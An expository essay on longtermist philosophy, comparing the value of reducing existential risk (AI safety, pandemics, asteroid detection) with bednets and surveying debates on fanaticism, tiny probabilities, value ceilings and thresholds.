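Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice relies on remote possibilities by removing the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and seeing how much has to be removed before the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to put public health ahead of the research. If spending $1 million has a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference, and each favourable assumption about the future is more likely than not, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. He warns against taking these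 numbers literally, but they show that two people can both favour the research while only one of them relies on a probability that most people would call absurd. They don't settle whether relying on such a probability is irrational.

### Why constant risk limits the stakes

Tarsney's *r* describes the world after the next thousand years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with the present century and assumes that every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *q*.

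If humanity survives this century, the expected value of all centuries, counting this one, is:

*v* + *v*(1 − *q*) + *v*(1 − *q*)² + … = *v*/*q*

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from *q* to (1 − *f*)*q*, so the chance of surviving the century rises by *fq*. The gain is:

*fq* × *v*/*q* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% each century, a humanity that gets through this one can expect five centuries in all. Halving this century's risk raises its chance of getting through by 10 percentage points, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% each century, humanity can expect 50 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises the chance by one percentage point, which is also worth half a century. The values match because halving a higher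 risk removes more of it, but the expected future is proportionally shorter. Eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value.

The result depends on *v* staying constant. If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk is worth more, but high risk then lowers that value because humanity is less likely to reach those centuries. The gain is enormous only if humanity is likely to survive long enough to benefit from the growth. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the value of a century grows with the cube of time, much as in Tarsney's space model. The gain is about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million times if it is 0.2%.

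Lowering risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth adds the value of just over half a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries, but it is hard to see how anyone today could achieve that.

Even Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, their most cautious, assumes that risk will fall, or at least has a fair chance of falling. It has humanity lasting 10,000 centuries on average, which would require a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century if the risk were constant. Yet they put the risk from AI alone at no less than 0.1% this century. If total risk stayed at 0.1% per century, humanity could expect only 1,000 centuries, or 10¹³ lives. According to a summary of another paper by Thorstad, he also argues more broadly that leading models neglect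 relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

### The time of perils

Someone who thinks risk is high today can still argue that the stakes are enormous if they also argue that the risk will fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces great danger for a while and then, if it survives, reaches lasting safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that technology arrives before the wisdom to use it.

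Thorstad shows that reducing risk this century brings a large gain only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He assumes a 20% risk per century and an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the gain is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the gain drops to 27, and if it lasts 50, to a tenth of a century. With a later risk of 1% per century, the gain is only 1.6 centuries even if the danger lasts just two.

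He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds none convincing. The philosopher Toby Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. That might justify more spending on safety, but not nearly enough to reduce risk as much as the hypothesis requires.

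The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can push risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And countries have an incentive to let others pay for safety, so actual spending may fall well short of the ideal.

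The remaining reason is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Colonists could also carry an engineered disease to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they are probably millennia away, which is too late to keep the dangerous period short.

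These objections weaken particular arguments for the hypothesis but don't show that it is false. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger by managing every other risk.

### What defenders say

Some defenders reply that permanent danger is also a bold hypothesis. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible at a 20% risk in each. Anyone who thinks the risk is 20% now must therefore believe that it rose recently. It might stay high until humanity dies out or fall again, and neither is an obvious default. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats constant risk as the neutral assumption. But the defenders' own hypothesis requires the risk to fall early and by a very large amount, and the reply gives no reason to expect either.

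Others point out that they only have to give a time of perils some probability, not believe in it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and risk then drops to one in a million per century. In that case, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 16,000 centuries, or 160 after multiplying by 1%. If risk stays constant, the same reduction gains a tenth of a century. Tarsney adds that if nobody knows the long-run rate of catastrophe, survival is evidence that the rate is low, so the risk people should expect falls as time passes, even if the true rate never changes.

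This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but it makes the argument rely on a scenario with a 1% probability, which accounts for almost all of the 160 centuries. His earlier warning that longtermists can accept only so many such discounts therefore applies. A defender who also gives 1% to space settlement and 1% to a very large population has a joint probability of one in a million, unless the assumptions tend to be true together. They might, since a civilisation capable of settling other stars may also be better at surviving.

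Defenders also cite asteroid detection, which relies on much better evidence than most longtermist projects. If it does more good than bednets, a donor who can give to anything has at least one better longtermist option. But the comparison depends on how long humanity would last after avoiding the asteroid. If other causes pose a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, and each century has 10 billion lives, the future holds about 50 billion lives. The $1.2 billion detection programme then saves about a sixth of a life in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 300,000 lives. A person who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity within decades should put little value on a telescope for finding asteroids that could hit a century from now.

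### What is left without the remote futures

We can test how much the argument depends on an enormous future by calculating how large the future must be for each programme to match bednets. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what each programme achieves and assumes 10 billion lives per century, with no space settlement or digital minds.

| Programme | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Future lives needed to match bednets | How long that would take |
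|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 250 years |
| Pandemics, $1 billion | 1 in 550 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 million years |
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 900 million years |

Suppose a donor ignores any future less than 10% likely, but gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting a million years on Earth. That chance alone contributes 10¹³ expected lives. AI safety then does 400 times as much good as bednets, and nearly all of that good comes more than a century from now. Pandemic spending does about 1/14 as much good as bednets, and asteroid detection about 1/9,000 as much.

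Spending on AI safety still looks good if existential risk stays at 20% per century, as Thorstad supposes. Humanity can then expect five more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 50 billion lives in total, and the spending does twice as much good as bednets. That is a respectable result for a charity, but far smaller than the astronomical advantage longtermists usually describe. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable at the current margin.

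For AI, the longtermist argument doesn't depend on a populated galaxy or a one in a trillion scenario if $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the chance is 10,000 times smaller, the break-even point rises from 250 years to 2.5 million years, longer than many mammal species last.

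## Whether tiny probabilities should be ignored

Some of these probabilities are tiny even by the defenders' own estimates, such as the one in a trillion chance that a $100 donation to AI safety averts a catastrophe. A donor might refuse to act on so small a chance, however much is at stake.

To set aside other complications, Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸).

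*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism more exactly as the view that, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *p* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example that, however good Utopia is, a tiny chance of Mega Utopia is better than Utopia for certain, provided that Mega Utopia is good enough. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because any *V* above *v*/*p* is large enough.

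Taking the gamble in the test case doesn't make someone a fanatic. They might accept odds of one in a trillion but refuse odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, however large the prize. Longtermism requires only that some gambles with tiny probabilities are worth taking, so it could be true even if fanaticism is false.

### Fifty thousand good deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a thousandth.

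| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 27,618 | 10²⁷⁶¹⁸ | 1 in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of these features:

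- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. The last ticket really is better than the first.
- **Timidity.** At least one swap isn't worth making, because no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" says little about intransitivity, which has a large literature. The standard objection is that intransitive preferences leave people open to exploitation. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the previous one, but prefers the first to the last, would pay the devil a small fee to trade the last ticket for the first and then begin swapping again. Most philosophers who reject fanaticism therefore have to defend some form of timidity.

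### What timidity costs

Beckstead and Thomas find cases where timidity is much harder to accept than refusing one of the devil's swaps. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid view might imply that no prize with a 9.9% chance is better than this. Now change the raffle so that a winning ticket usually saves 10,000 people, but 1% of the time saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. Change it again, so that a winning ticket usually saves 100,000 people and otherwise 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, and a view that implies otherwise is wrong.

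Timidity can also make a choice depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose one project has a tiny chance of creating some happy lives, while another has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain some happy lives in exactly the cases where the second project would succeed. If we count everyone, the first project slightly raises the chance that there are any happy lives at all, while the second adds vastly more lives in cases where there would be some anyway. In some cases of this kind, a timid view implies that the second project isn't better.

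### Wilkinson's defence

Most people reject fanaticism because it sounds absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people treated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings give us reason to be cautious about our reactions to the test case, although they don't show which way we are wrong.

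In his more direct arguments, Wilkinson tries to show that the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone wouldn't give up saving 1,000 lives for a one in a trillion chance of saving any number of people, but would give up saving one life for the same chance of saving some large enough number. If the number of lives on each side of that second trade is multiplied by 1,000, the odds and proportions stay the same, but the person now refuses. Wilkinson finds it strange that scale alone should reverse the choice if every life counts equally.

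If someone wouldn't give up even one life, or any smaller benefit, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an astronomical benefit, their ranking of the options has to change abruptly at some probability between one in a trillion and certainty. At that point, a trivial benefit is at least as good as an astronomical one that is imperceptibly less likely.

Wilkinson's strongest argument uses stochastic dominance, which Tarsney had already applied to this problem. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Almost no decision theorist denies that the dominant option is better.

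Neither option in the test case dominates the other if we count only the lives at stake in it. That can change if we count everyone who ever lives, including the people of the ancient Indus Valley, about whom we know little. For any target total, saving 1,000 people helps to reach it only if the rest of history falls short by no more than 1,000 lives. If the gamble pays off, it helps even when the rest of history falls far short, as long as the prize is large enough. So if our uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every target and is therefore the better option.

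Opponents of fanaticism therefore have to prefer the gamble as long as they don't know exactly how well life went in the Indus Valley. But they know in advance that if historians established this, they would judge the gamble no better than the sure thing. Whatever the historians found, the same known amount would be added to both options. Opponents could avoid this problem by letting known facts about the past affect the choice, but then they would need to study ancient history before deciding where to donate. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also argues that intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

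### Russell's criticism

Wilkinson assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that fanatics violate this assumption too. If fanaticism is true, there are games like the St Petersburg game that are better than any prize they can pay. Suppose you can play either of two such games, and the second has slightly better prizes. The second dominates the first, so it is better now. But whatever you learned the second would pay, it would then be worth only that finite prize, and the first game, still unplayed, would be at least as good.

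Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict each other. Russell finds a similar problem with the argument about distant galaxies. That argument seems to rely on the principle that adding the same far-off lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this principle with coin tosses that determine how many happy lives there will be. You toss a bonus coin once, then toss another coin until it lands heads.

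| Lottery | Bonus heads, first head on toss 1, 2, 3 … | Bonus tails, first head on toss 1, 2, 3 … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of producing one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has a 1/2 chance of producing two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on, so it dominates both. If far-off lives never affect a ranking, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both pairs produce the same number of lives whatever the outcome. Either far-off lives can affect the ranking, or something besides the number of lives matters.

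The contradiction disappears if the principle covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this weaker version still supports fanaticism. Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the idea that far-off lives are irrelevant seems to apply equally to infinite gambles. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His results remove much of its appeal as the tidy, principled option, but they don't make it easier to turn down the improved raffles.

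### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism may also justify more than a longtermist wants. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, who can save one life with bednets or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the research succeeds and the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, minds could live on happily for ever. Wilkinson accepts that the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A fanatic who favours AI safety over bednets because of the size of the future therefore needs another reason not to abandon AI safety for a project like this.

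Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. In their example, a distant civilisation is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If its people were fanatics, they would probably still spend nearly all their resources looking for it and almost nothing on building a utopia. For now, helping humanity survive might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite payoffs. But for a fanatic, the main reason to prevent a catastrophe would be that our descendants might discover how to create infinite value.

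Kosonen's thesis opens with a darker example, a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, humanity settles distant galaxies and lives in bliss, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for 50 years, after which Satan returns with the same offer. The chance of heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but Satan promises enough happy planets to make up for those odds. Pascal accepts every time, so people will almost certainly suffer for a billion years. The example also undermines a common defence of maximising expected value, that it works out best in the long run.

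Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, much as the sum in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging does not converge. If so, someone who relied on expected value alone would have no basis for ranking any real option above another, including AI safety above bednets.

### A ceiling on value

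The most orthodox way to avoid fanaticism is to keep multiplying values by probabilities but put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The devil's swaps then stop being worthwhile once the ticket's prize is close to that limit. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply such a limit. This approach also satisfies the principle about learning that fanatics violate.

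The effect on longtermism depends on how high the ceiling is. If every life counts fully up to the ceiling, the ceiling has the same effect as a limit on *N*, so the earlier break-even sizes of the future apply. AI safety can do more good than bednets only if the ceiling is above 25 billion lives. For pandemic spending, the ceiling must be above about 140 trillion, and for asteroid detection, above 90 quadrillion. In the test case, the gamble is better only if the ceiling is above 10¹⁵ lives.

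A ceiling on value low enough to reject AI safety would have strange results. About 100 billion humans have already lived. If their lives count towards the total, it may already be close to the ceiling, and saving more people with bednets would also add very little. The ranking of bednets and AI safety would then depend on the exact shape of the curve and on how well past lives went. Kosonen shows that if people also add up welfare across lives, a ceiling can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

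Beckstead and Thomas give another example, in which a coin toss decides your future. One option gives you 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and you should take the first option.

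A ceiling on value doesn't rule out favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't completely rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already close to the ceiling, so modestly benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore be better.

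They also doubt that there is any limit to how bad things can get, since another year of suffering seems just as bad however many came before it. If there is a limit to how good things can get but not to how bad, the argument for preventing extinction may weaken while the argument for preventing a vast, badly run future does not.

### Thresholds

A more direct solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility when facing a St Petersburg game or a Pascal's mugging will probably end up poor for no good reason. According to Wilkinson, Monton adds that we live only once. A policy that does well on average over countless gambles isn't much use to someone who won't live long enough to benefit from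 it.

Wilkinson thinks it may be right to ignore tiny probabilities in choices about one's own life, but finds the case for doing so less convincing in ethics, where how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions. This is a fair reply if those people's gambles are independent and numerous enough, but donations to AI safety are only partly independent.

The philosopher Nick Smith gives another argument for a threshold. He argues that nobody can work with perfectly precise probabilities, so a rule that lets us ignore events with no chance of happening must also let us ignore events with almost no chance. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and that adding one margin after another would eventually let us ignore everything.

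Philosophers have proposed very different thresholds below which probabilities can be ignored. In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen explains that the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

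The choice of threshold matters less than whether we apply it to the probability of a catastrophe or to the probability that a donation changes what happens. In the first case we ignore a catastrophe if it is improbable enough, and in the second we ignore a donation if it is unlikely enough to make a difference. The table applies each threshold to both kinds of probability, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

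| Event | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe this century | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety averts it | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| $10,000 for AI safety averts it | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A large asteroid causes extinction this century | 1 in 15 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
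| $1.2 billion for asteroid detection averts it | 1 in 300 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

If the threshold applies to the probability of an outcome, even Buffon's threshold doesn't exclude AI risk. If it applies to the probability that an action makes a difference, Buffon's threshold rules out a billion-dollar programme and Condorcet's only just allows it. Monton's threshold rules out the mugger's offer but allows every longtermist option in the table, including a $10,000 donation.

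Ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold seems to support what Kosonen calls the Low Risks Argument, that existential risks are so improbable that we should ignore them. She first replies that published estimates are far above such a threshold. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, and a 1 in 30 chance of one from engineered pandemics.

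But the thresholds can't be applied until someone decides what counts as a single outcome, because any risk can be divided finely enough to fall below them. Kosonen's example is a catastrophic pandemic that strikes between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. Ord's overall risk of 1 in 6 per century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 5.3 million per hour, so anyone applying Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold would ignore the risk in every hour.

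A perfectly sharp dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore every place the dart could land. Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as the same, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each extra second before a catastrophe might add a little value and so create a new outcome. The simple rule also treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than nothing, though the ticket can't do any harm.

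The bigger threat to longtermism is a threshold for differences, which the No Difference argument relies on. Besides the problems already described, such a threshold can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Tail discounting

Tail discounting ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignores a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties. This avoids the problem of how finely to describe outcomes, because an outcome's place in the ranking depends only on its value.

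Kosonen argues that extinction is probably not in either tail, so it would not be ignored. Suppose each tail has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and extinction has a probability of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance of something worse, such as a cruel regime that lasts for millions of years, and most other futures are better than extinction, then extinction lies between the tails and counts in full. It would be ignored only if the total probability of worse outcomes were below 1 in 10,000.

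Tail discounting also still counts small reductions in risk. Suppose spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099%, and extinction is the worst possible outcome. Removing the worst 0.01% of outcomes from each option leaves a risk of 0.09% without the spending and 0.089% with it. The reduction is still 1 in 100,000, even though that is a tenth of the threshold. A rule that ignored differences in probability below the same threshold would treat the spending as worthless.

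The rule excludes even enormous futures if they are improbable enough. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it excludes a future in space if the total probability of that future is lower than the threshold. The argument for AI safety still holds, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures it doesn't depend on a future in space.

But an altruist who uses tail discounting may still have to pay Bostrom's mugger. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, which are equivalent to about 50 trillion lives. If larger futures than that are reasonably likely, adding those days to a short or unhappy future produces a total well within the normal range, so the offer would count for the same reason an unlikely extinction does. Tail discounting works better against the mugger if Pascal considers only his own life, because the prize would be far better than anything else that could happen to him.

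Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also creates the sharp cut-off that Wilkinson warned about. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this rule, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

Kosonen thinks the most serious problem is that someone who follows the rule can be led into a money pump, a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and you hold a ticket that gives you a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a trillion lives if two fair coins both land heads, and does nothing otherwise.

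1. Before the toss, your overall chance of saving the trillion is 1 in 20,000. That is below the threshold, so you treat the ticket as almost worthless. A dealer offers to swap it for one that saves 1,000 lives for certain if both coins land heads. He charges $4,000, enough to save one life with bednets, and you accept.
2. If both coins land heads, the dealer offers your old ticket back for another $4,000. It now has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a trillion people, which is above the threshold, so you prefer it to saving 1,000 for certain. You pay again.

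You now have the ticket you started with and have spent $8,000. If the coins landed any other way, you have lost $4,000 for nothing. You could avoid this by planning to make the first trade and refuse the second, but then you would have to turn down an offer that, by your own rule, is far better than what you have. Kosonen calls such money pumps a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities.

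### Leaving it to dominance

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a rule that doesn't need a threshold, under which we are required to reject an option only if another option stochastically dominates it. Although this sounds far too weak, since neither AI safety nor bednets dominates the other in isolation, a long shot can dominate a sure thing when we are uncertain enough about the value of everything else, as with the Indus Valley. Anyone who cares about the total value in the universe is deeply uncertain about most of it, including how many other planets have inhabitants.

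The required uncertainty is easy to calculate for Cauchy distributions, a family of widely spread probability distributions. If the sure option saves *v* lives and the gamble succeeds with probability *p*, Wilkinson notes that a spread of *v*/*p* lives is enough, provided the prize is sufficiently large. For $1 billion of spending on AI safety, this is 250,000 × 100,000, or 25 billion lives. For asteroid detection, the figure is 90 quadrillion.

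The rule stops requiring a gamble once the probability is too low for our uncertainty to make up for it. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that people with reasonable beliefs about the universe should take many such gambles at odds of 1 in a billion or better, and probably at much longer odds too. The 1 in a billion figure is a conservative estimate, not a sharp cut-off. By that standard, the rule favours the billion-dollar AI programme and, narrowly, pandemic spending, at 1 in 550 million. It may not favour the asteroid programme, at 1 in 300 billion, or a $100 gift to AI safety, at 1 in a trillion.

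Below that range, the rule permits either choice. Russell calls this a "half-hearted" rejection of fanaticism, because the long shot is no longer better than the sure thing but isn't worse either. An individual donor may be comfortable with that conclusion, but it isn't enough to support strong longtermism, the view that the options that are best for the far future are better overall, not just permissible.

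The rule also makes our obligations depend on how uncertain we are about distant planets. If astronomers discovered exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained, a donor who had been required to fund AI safety might become free to fund bednets instead. Tarsney defends this result, but it resembles an implication of rejecting fanaticism that Wilkinson finds absurd. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the people their choice affects, because they have no reason to include the rest of the universe in the total.

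### When nobody knows which rule is right

Each of these rules faces many objections, so it would be rash to be certain of any of them. One response is to give each rule a probability and maximise expected value across them. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest assumptions, anyone who does this must be a fanatic if they think there is any chance that value has no upper limit.

Suppose a donor is nearly certain that no outcome can be worth more than 10 billion lives. On that view, spending $1 billion on AI safety is worth at most 100,000 lives, which is 150,000 fewer than spending it on bednets. If value has no ceiling and 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the AI safety spending is worth a billion lives. Assuming that a life counts equally on both views, AI safety is the better choice if the donor gives the no-ceiling view a probability above about 1 in 6,700. With 10²⁴ lives at stake,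 a probability of 1 in 67 trillion is enough.

This looks like the original problem, with an improbable moral theory in place of an improbable event. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the problem may be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty this way. Some philosophers think people should act on the theory they find most likely. On that view, this donor would buy bednets.

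## What remains of longtermist priorities without AI

Most rules for handling small probabilities count less heavily against AI safety than against other longtermist projects, because its estimated chance of success is much higher. Someone who distrusts the AI estimates will want to know how well the other projects compare on their own. Greaves and MacAskill compare three programmes with bednets, using each of their three estimates of the number of future lives.

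| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the largest estimate, even asteroid detection does more than ten million times as much good as bednets. On the middle estimate, it does about 11 times as much good, and pandemic prevention does about 7,000 times as much. Strong longtermism requires only one option that clearly beats the best near-term option, so on either of these estimates, removing AI changes what longtermists should fund but doesn't refute strong longtermism. On the smallest estimate, only AI safety clearly beats the best near-term option.

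The larger estimates depend on very small probabilities, though. If the 10¹⁸ lives come from a one in a billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System, spending $1 billion on pandemics has about a 1 in 550 quadrillion chance of bringing that future about. Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, which is about 55 times as likely.

Pandemic prevention can also be as cost-effective as bednets even if humanity never settles space. This requires a 1 in 700 chance that humanity survives for the full billion years that Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion lives per century. Asteroid detection would require a 90% chance of that future.

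### Where the figures come from

Of these priorities, asteroid detection has the best evidence but the lowest estimated benefit per dollar. The weakest inputs to that estimate are the 1% chance that a large impact causes extinction and the 5% by which a warning cuts that risk. Even if both figures were 100%, each $100 would save about 0.06 lives on the smallest estimate of the future population, only twice as many as bednets.

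NASA's Spaceguard Survey has already found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all those over 10 kilometres in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate is that the survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, saved 0.05 lives per $100. Asteroid detection was once more cost-effective than bednets, even without assuming space settlement, but it no longer is because most of the work is done.

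The pandemic figure is based on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years. Their estimates range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method with the highest estimates, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves thought flawed, and take the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%.

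The risk estimate is the weakest input to this comparison. On the smallest estimate of future lives, pandemic spending does about a thirty-seventh as much good as bednets if the risk is 1 in 600,000, and 320 times as much if it is 1 in 50.

Greaves and MacAskill also deliberately chose an unfavourable cost figure. The $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of what the health programme might cost, and the programme isn't designed to prevent extinction. If it cost $180 billion, it would be as cost-effective as bednets on the smallest estimate. Its narrow shortfall in the table is therefore weak evidence that pandemic prevention is less cost-effective than bednets.

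The cost assumptions also explain most of AI safety's lead over pandemic prevention. On these figures AI safety does 5,500 times as much good, but the assumed risk of catastrophe is only 22 times higher. The remaining factor of 250 comes from Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that removing 1% of the risk takes $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. They have some reason to treat the two differently, since they compare carefully targeted spending in a neglected field with a general improvement in health care. But nobody has much evidence that $1 billion would remove 1% of either risk. If well-targeted pandemic work could do this, it would save 4.5 lives per $100 on the smallest estimate, or 180 times as many as bednets.

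All these figures count only the prevention of extinction or, for AI, something as bad. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* that standard population models don't support the idea that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone matters far more than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99%. If they are right, the long-run case for pandemic work includes preventing plagues that humanity would survive, and the table leaves out that part of its value.

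### How long humanity has to last

Kosonen makes a similar comparison for an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and could save 2.5 lives with bednets. Kosonen asks how many people the far future must contain for each cause to do better than bednets, and how long humanity would have to last to produce that many people. She assumes a constant population of 11 billion, with each person living for 80 years.

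| Cause | Future lives needed | Expected lifespan of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The two longer times are about a third shorter than the break-even times given earlier for the same programmes, mainly because her assumptions imply nearly 14 billion new people per century instead of 10 billion.

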